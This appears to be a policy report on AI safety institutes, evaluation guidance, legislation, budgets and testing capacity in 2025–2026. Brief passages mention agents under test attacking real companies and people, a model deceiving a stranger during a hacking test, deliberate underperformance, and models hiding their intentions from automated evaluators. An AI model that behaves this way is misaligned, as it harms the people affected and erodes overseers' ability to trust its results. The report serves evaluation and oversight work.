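NIST has tried to turn what evaluators have learned into guidance that any developer can read. Its main document on dangerous uses, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, recommends that developers anticipate how people might misuse a model, measure that risk, protect the model from theft and deal with the risk before release. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, published the first draft in July 2024, a month before it signed its first access agreements, so the draft came before CAISI had any results of its own from unreleased models.

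CAISI and UK AISI had jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 by the time the second draft came out in January 2025. This draft included more on evaluation methods and on cyber, chemical and biological misuse. The tests, the public comments on the first draft, or both may have contributed to these additions. CAISI took further comments until 15 March 2025, according to the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Guidelines* (2024). NIST's list of the center's news does not include a final version.

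NIST's later documents on evaluation are closer to CAISI's daily work. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft on how to run automated tests so that others can trust and reproduce them, with comments due by 31 March 2026. Another CAISI paper argues that evaluators should state the statistical model they use to analyse their results, as CAISI does when it estimates how far Chinese models are behind American ones.

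Some of the guidance comes from other kinds of evidence. NIST used workshops and published research to write its paper on monitoring models after release. In August 2026 it also issued a draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, for organisations whose uses of AI need very different tests. The framework is general and did not come from frontier testing.

CAISI's new practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation have the clearest connection to recent findings. They were published after a summer in which agents under test attacked real companies and people, and they address this kind of incident. Developers' own incidents probably influenced the practices as much as the one at UK AISI did.

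None of this guidance is compulsory, so a developer can disregard a NIST draft without penalty. CAISI may have more influence through government purchasing, where a poor evaluation could lose a developer a large customer. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, to support evaluations when agencies procure AI through a platform called USAi.

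### The European Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has more legal weight. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, while others must show it in another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

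The safety and security chapter has ten commitments and applies only to the most capable models. A signatory must write a risk framework, much like those described in the previous section. It must then test its models for at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, report serious incidents and, in most cases, have independent outsiders evaluate its models.

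Independent experts finished the EU's code of practice before the EU had any results of its own. The EU AI Office could not compel a company to provide a model until August 2026, more than a year later. Some of the code's requirements resemble the institutes' methods. For instance, testers must try to draw out the model's full ability, with the sort of effort a real attacker might make, and guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. UK AISI had published similar advice in 2024, but so had developers and private evaluators such as METR. The drafters also consulted hundreds of organisations, so the resemblance does not prove that the requirements came from UK AISI.

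The institutes' later results could affect what the code requires in practice. Signatories must protect a model's weights from theft, but the code exempts a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download. A thief would gain little by stealing such a model. A new open-weight model can therefore remove the duty to protect older closed ones. CAISI and UK AISI measure how far open models trail closed ones, and both found in July that the best open models were only months behind. A company could cite such results to claim the exemption, though it would have to show that its model was weaker in general and not only at hacking.

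### California's SB 53

California passed the first American state law aimed specifically at frontier developers, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest duties apply only to those with annual revenues above $500 million.

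These large developers must publish a risk framework, follow it, and release a report with each new frontier model. The report must summarise the company's assessment of catastrophic risks and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. A catastrophic risk is one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

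SB 53 requires large developers to publish risk frameworks, which they were already doing voluntarily after the Seoul summit. The law now makes it risky for them to stop or to break their own promises. It does not say what level of ability is dangerous. It uses computing power to decide which developers it covers, so test results cannot change a developer's status under the law. The institutes' findings matter mainly because a company may have to mention them in its reports.

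The incident-reporting rules show the disadvantage of legislating before the evidence arrives. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Most kinds of qualifying incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. A model deceiving its own developer to escape controls also qualifies, if the deception greatly increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. In July 2026, Mythos 5 deceived a stranger during a British test of hacking ability and caused no known harm. An incident like this would probably not qualify, although this one was one of the most informative of the year.

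The legislature required California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and to recommend changes in light of new evidence. Lawyers have also begun to use the law without relying on the state. Duball reports that a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack cites the law to argue that a model's autonomy is no defence.

### The international network and the safety report

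The recommendations of the international network of institutes come more directly from testing than the other public documents do. In the network's first joint exercise, in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They wanted to find out whether institutes in different countries could get comparable results on general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. Small differences in how they set up the tests affected the results.

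A second exercise in early 2025 covered ten languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and the testers found that people needed to check the grading done by models. The third exercise, in mid-2025, tested agents and covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber-attacks. It gave the institutes practice in comparing the steps agents took as well as their final answers.

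The network used this experience in its statements on good practice. NIST lists one on key practices and open questions in evaluation, and the AI Security Institute says members continued the work in Seoul in July 2026. These statements can help a new institute avoid known mistakes. They may also make it easier for a developer to accept one country's results in place of another's, which would address companies' old complaint about having to satisfy a different tester in each country. But members don't have to follow the statements, which cover how to measure a danger but not how much of it to allow.

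The International AI Safety Report is meant to give governments a shared account of the evidence. The countries at the Bletchley summit commissioned it, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and UK AISI provides its secretariat. About 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. They reviewed the institutes' published tests along with a much larger amount of academic and company research, and deliberately made no policy recommendations.

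This limits what the report can do directly, but it may be why about 30 governments with very different policies support it. The report also gives test results a wider audience. A minister who would never read a technical paper on cyber ranges may read a summary of it there, along with the reasons for doubting it. However, the report cannot include results that the institutes keep secret, and it appears only once a year, apart from shorter updates. The February edition came out two months before Mythos Preview, so its main account of cyber risk was soon out of date.

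### When a result comes before a rule

Cyber-security offers the most likely example of a test result becoming a rule. UK AISI published its scores for Mythos Preview in April 2026, the White House was considering an executive order by early May, and Trump signed one in June with a threshold based on cyber ability. The June request to OpenAI also used Mythos Preview for comparison. This sequence makes it likely that evidence of this kind shaped the order, but an institute's tests may not have been decisive. Anthropic had already announced that the model was dangerous and restricted access to it, which would have alarmed officials even without the British tests.

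Even in this case, the result had a more visible influence on the decision to have a threshold than on what the threshold would be. Trump signed the order before the agencies had chosen a benchmark, so they had to find a measurement to fit the rule. NIST's misuse guidance, the EU code and SB 53 also came before most of the relevant evidence, so they ask developers to measure risks and explain their decisions, and mostly don't specify a dangerous level of ability.

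A general duty to use up-to-date methods lets the institutes raise the standard by publishing better tests, which is useful when models improve every few months. If a legislature had written UK AISI's apprentice-level cyber tasks into law in 2024 as a danger threshold, models would have crossed it within about a year, and lawmakers might have taken longer to agree on a new one. The drawback of a general duty is that the company, not the public authority, usually decides how much risk the results represent.

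## Staff, money and speed

The institutes recruit from the same small group of specialists as the companies they test. They also have to work at the companies' pace, and a leading developer may now release several models in a few months. UK AISI has about eight times as much money as CAISI, although most of the leading developers are American.

### Budgets and headcounts

When Ian Hogarth arrived as chair in June 2023, the British science department employed one AI researcher. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers, as Hogarth wrote in AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024). DSIT (2026) put the number of technical staff at over 100 in its annual report of 14 July. UK AISI has about 200 staff, including people in policy, operations and national security, according to the Civil Service's recent job advertisement *Director AISI*.

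The department has set aside £240 million for UK AISI over the four financial years from 2026–27 to 2029–30, an average of £60 million a year. This lets the institute plan work that takes longer than one annual budget.

CAISI depends on yearly funding decisions by Congress. In a statement quoted by Federal Budget IQ, Congress directed NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement in the 2026 financial year, including up to $10 million for CAISI. NIST's budget office puts the center's current funding slightly higher, at $11.0 million (Gates and Szakal, *NIST Budget Update*, presentation, 16 June 2026).

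The same presentation includes a request to raise CAISI's funding to $28.0 million in the 2027 financial year. The extra money would pay for tests of commercial models for cyber, chemical and biological threats, and for more analysis of Chinese models. The administration requested this increase while proposing to cut NIST's laboratory programs from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, so testing was a priority. But in November, ABC News still reported the center's allocation as $10 million. Even $28 million would be about a third of the British institute's budget.

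In June a House committee advanced a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte that would establish the center in law and authorize funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately, but the law would make it harder for a future administration to close the center.

NIST's presentation gives no headcount for CAISI, which the Associated Press story calls "tiny". If each employee cost $250,000 a year with overheads, the $11 million budget would pay for at most 44 people, with nothing left for computing or contractors.

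Figures for other institutes are older and harder to compare. In May 2024 the European Commission said the EU AI Office would employ more than 140 people, but only one of the office's units deals with the safety of general-purpose models. Canada gave its institute C$50 million over five years when it opened in November 2024, or C$10 million a year, which is less than CAISI receives.

### Pay and recruitment

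UK AISI offers most technical recruits between £65,000 and £145,000 a year. Ordinary civil service pay would be much lower, so the institute adds a technical allowance that can double it. At one grade, the base salary is £47,355 and the allowance brings the total to as much as £95,000. The institute also pays 28.97% of the base salary into a pension, about £13,700 at that grade.

Developers pay far more than government institutes. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI commonly advertised research engineering jobs in San Francisco at $300,000 or more, not counting shares. UK AISI's £145,000 was worth a little under $200,000 at that year's exchange rates. The main US federal pay scale stopped at $195,200 in 2025, so American agencies also have difficulty matching developers' salaries. Cavanaugh and Camilleri nevertheless credit UK AISI with attracting top technical talent on lower salaries than the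 private sector's.

AISI competes for staff partly through the work itself. Its *Careers* page offers applicants access to several frontier models before release, plenty of computing power, and freedom to do research without pressure to make a product. An interruption in access like the one in September 2026 could therefore hurt recruitment as well as testing.

Hiring speed matters too, because AI companies commonly take about a week to get a recruit from application to first day. The British civil service normally has to hire through fair and open competition, which takes much longer, but a 2010 law allows exceptions when the needs of the civil service justify them. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how it and UK AISI piloted "class approvals" in 2024. These let the institute fill a small number of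 specialist jobs without an open competition for each one, as long as it kept to agreed types of role and interviewed candidates on both technical skill and behaviour. The Commission monitored the results and then raised the number of exceptions the department could make.

The Commission describes such exceptions as a way to get specialist skills "for a fixed period". The exceptions make hiring easier, but when the period ends the institute may have to replace these people or find another way to keep them. Hiring without open competition could also favour people already known to the staff, which is one reason the Commission requires reports and publishes the senior appointments.

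UK AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical work and sponsor their visas. Security vetting is a bigger obstacle than nationality. The institute tells applicants that lower levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest level usually requires ten. Not every job needs vetting, but a specialist who has just moved from California may be unable to work with secret intelligence for years. Few people will have both the AI knowledge and the clearance the institute needs.

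CAISI can reduce its own shortage of experts by using its taskforce to borrow weapons and cyber-security specialists from other agencies. It could not afford to employ these specialists itself, but their own agencies may need them at the same time.

### Departures and changes of leadership

CAISI had two directors in four months. The government hired the first in April 2026 and fired him within days, according to the Associated Press. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months. *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the departure was confirmed on 20 July. The head of NIST, CAISI's much larger parent agency, has since also served as CAISI's acting director. Other staff have also left.

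These changes came while the government was setting up its classified cyber threshold and restricting new models, when a permanent director could have argued for CAISI's role. CAISI kept testing, and published its assessment of GLM-5.2 three days before Fall's resignation became public and its assessment of GLM-5.3 two months after.

The plan to move three senior officials to the White House would take more people out of the center's chain of command. According to a Reuters report on 12 October, a White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. The move could get test results to decision-makers sooner. But if the officials spend their time on White House business, the center, which has perhaps a few dozen staff, will lose much of its management. The report did not name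 the officials, and it is unclear whether they have moved.

*AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it*, a Federal News Network commentary from 29 October 2026, calls for the government to start rebuilding its expertise at once. The $28 million request would help, but money cannot quickly replace people who know how the tests work.

UK AISI has also changed leaders often. Ilott was director in November 2024. Adam Beaumont, who was director by the end of 2025, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* (2025) of having joined "only a few months ago". By 30 November 2026 the directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. The careers page now lists Geoffrey Irving and Yarin Gal, two of the research leaders from 2024, as former staff.

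Jade Leung joined the institute in October 2023, became chief technology officer the next year, and has stayed on with wider duties. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced on 23 September that Leung would also advise the government's AI Taskforce on security.

When experienced testers leave, a testing institute loses their knowledge as well as the time it takes to hire replacements. Experienced testers know which odd results come from a faulty prompt and whom to call at each developer. Some of this knowledge is now in UK AISI's software, written protocols and Engineering Playbook, which should make it less vulnerable to turnover than it was when a few dozen people did everything. A tester who leaves for a developer may also take knowledge of confidential tests, which gives the institute a reason to keep replacing its test tasks.

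### What a test costs

MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) summarises a July briefing by UK AISI. The institute warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" because tests with small token budgets can miss what a model can do.

So far, expert time has usually cost more than computing. One full attempt at The Last Ones, the simulated network attack, cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, so ten attempts cost about $850. A human expert would need about 20 hours, so timing one would cost $3,000 at an assumed $150 an hour, and a reliable comparison needs several experts. Staff also have to build the network, check that it works and read what the model did.

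Longer tests would raise both costs. Token use grows roughly in proportion to the time a human would take. If the cost of an attempt does too, an attack that takes an expert 200 hours would cost about $850 per attempt. Ten attempts on each of ten networks that difficult would cost $85,000 per model, or $2.55 million a year for 30 models. That is almost a quarter of CAISI's current budget and about 3% of UK AISI's. Timing one expert on one of those networks would take five working weeks.

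Secure facilities add less visible expense and delays. Testers need isolated machines, protection for unreleased models and, for some tasks, classified rooms and staff with security clearances. Security work after UK AISI's July incident interrupted its highest-risk cyber tests for about nine weeks, and more computing power could not have shortened that delay.

Software can save some effort by ending a test early. A tool called optstop stops a test once its estimate is precise enough, so that staff do not have to fix the number of attempts in advance. The saving depends on the model's success rate. If p is the success rate and the attempts are independent, the number needed for a 95% margin of error of ten percentage points is roughly

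n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / 0.10²

Testing a model that succeeds half the time takes about 96 attempts, but testing one that succeeds 90% of the time takes about 35. A fixed plan of 96 attempts would waste nearly two-thirds of them on the second model.

Early stopping needs care because a few lucky results can make an estimate look more precise than it is. If a model succeeds in its first five attempts, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, although the model's true success rate could easily be 70%. Testers can set a minimum number of attempts and use statistical methods that allow for repeated checking. Early stopping is also a poor choice when testers are looking for rare behaviour, such as sabotage in one run out of a thousand, because they need many runs to have a good chance of seeing it.

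### Release dates and testing time

Anthropic's releases in 2026 show how little time the institutes have. The company brought out at least nine models in the 24 weeks from 7 April, when it announced Mythos Preview, to 22 September, when it released Opus 5.5. That is an average of one every three weeks, which was also the exact gap between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

The table compares this pace with the length of UK AISI's light, standard and elevated tests, as the institute described them in 2024. Each row includes the time for any lighter tests that come first, and the last row assumes that "several weeks" means four.

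| Depth of testing | Time for one model | Fits a three-week gap? | Time for nine models, one after another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 1–2 weeks | Yes | 9–18 weeks |
| Standard | 2–4 weeks | Only if it goes quickly | 18–36 weeks |
| Elevated | 6–8 weeks | No | 54–72 weeks |

One team could give all nine models a light test within the 24 weeks. It could finish standard tests on all of them only by working near its fastest pace, and elevated tests would take it more than a year. Three teams could manage the elevated tests, but the institute would need up to nine if two other developers released models as often. UK AISI could form nine teams of about 11 people from its technical staff, but that would leave almost nobody for research. CAISI could form far fewer teams of that size.

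The example overstates the work because not every release is an entirely new model. Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 share an underlying model, so testers could reuse many results and concentrate on the differences in safeguards. But the example also assumes that each model arrives as soon as the institute finishes testing the last one, and developers do not schedule releases around testing. Executive Order 14409 allows the US government at most 30 days, which is enough for a light test and usually a standard one, but too short for the elevated tests or most experiments with people.

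Frontier models also improve while a slow test is running. If the length of cyber task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by about 30% during an eight-week test. The result would still be accurate for the model tested, but ministers would be using it to prepare for stronger ones.

### Ways to save time

Testing an earlier version of a model lets staff begin while the developer is finishing the final one. They can repair their tools, find the best prompts and identify areas of concern before their short period with the release version. But the model may improve in between. The first version of Mythos Preview never completed the Cooling Tower network, but a later one did. An institute that relied on the first result would have been wrong about an important ability within weeks. Institutes should therefore repeat at least the light tests on the version the developer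 plans to release, although this uses up some of the time saved.

Testing during training starts even earlier, which could spread the work over months and reveal dangers that arise while the company is using the model internally. But a half-trained model may not yet be able to use tools or follow long instructions, so a low score is weak evidence about the finished product. The company may also add refusals at a later stage of training, in which case the institute cannot test them yet. Each extra version adds a secret to protect and a set of results to interpret. Training tests would help most as an alarm, with a large rise in a few well-chosen scores prompting a fuller investigation.

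Outside contractors could provide specialists without the delays of government hiring, and could take on extra work when several models need testing at once. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that UK AISI help set requirements for private testing firms, which Britain's national accreditation service could then certify. They also warn against giving the institute's technical staff too many new roles.

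Contractors bring problems of independence and security. A firm that tests models for a government may also want work from the developers, as Irregular has had from OpenAI. Using more firms also increases the chances of a mistake like the configuration error behind the incidents in Anthropic's outside tests. An institute would have to check its contractors' systems and repeat some of their tests, so it would still need its own experts.

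Automated evaluators offer the largest saving, because models can write scenarios, play the people in them and read thousands of records overnight. Suppose an institute makes 1,000 runs, ten of which contain serious misconduct. If the evaluator catches 90% of the bad runs and wrongly flags 2% of the others, staff read about 29 records instead of 1,000 and find nine of the ten bad runs.

Nobody knows an AI evaluator's error rates for new kinds of misconduct. The evaluator may share the blind spots of the model it is judging, especially if both come from the same developer, and a model that can hide its intentions from a person may also hide them from the evaluator. Staff can measure some of these errors by planting known examples of misconduct and reading a random sample of the runs that the evaluator passed.
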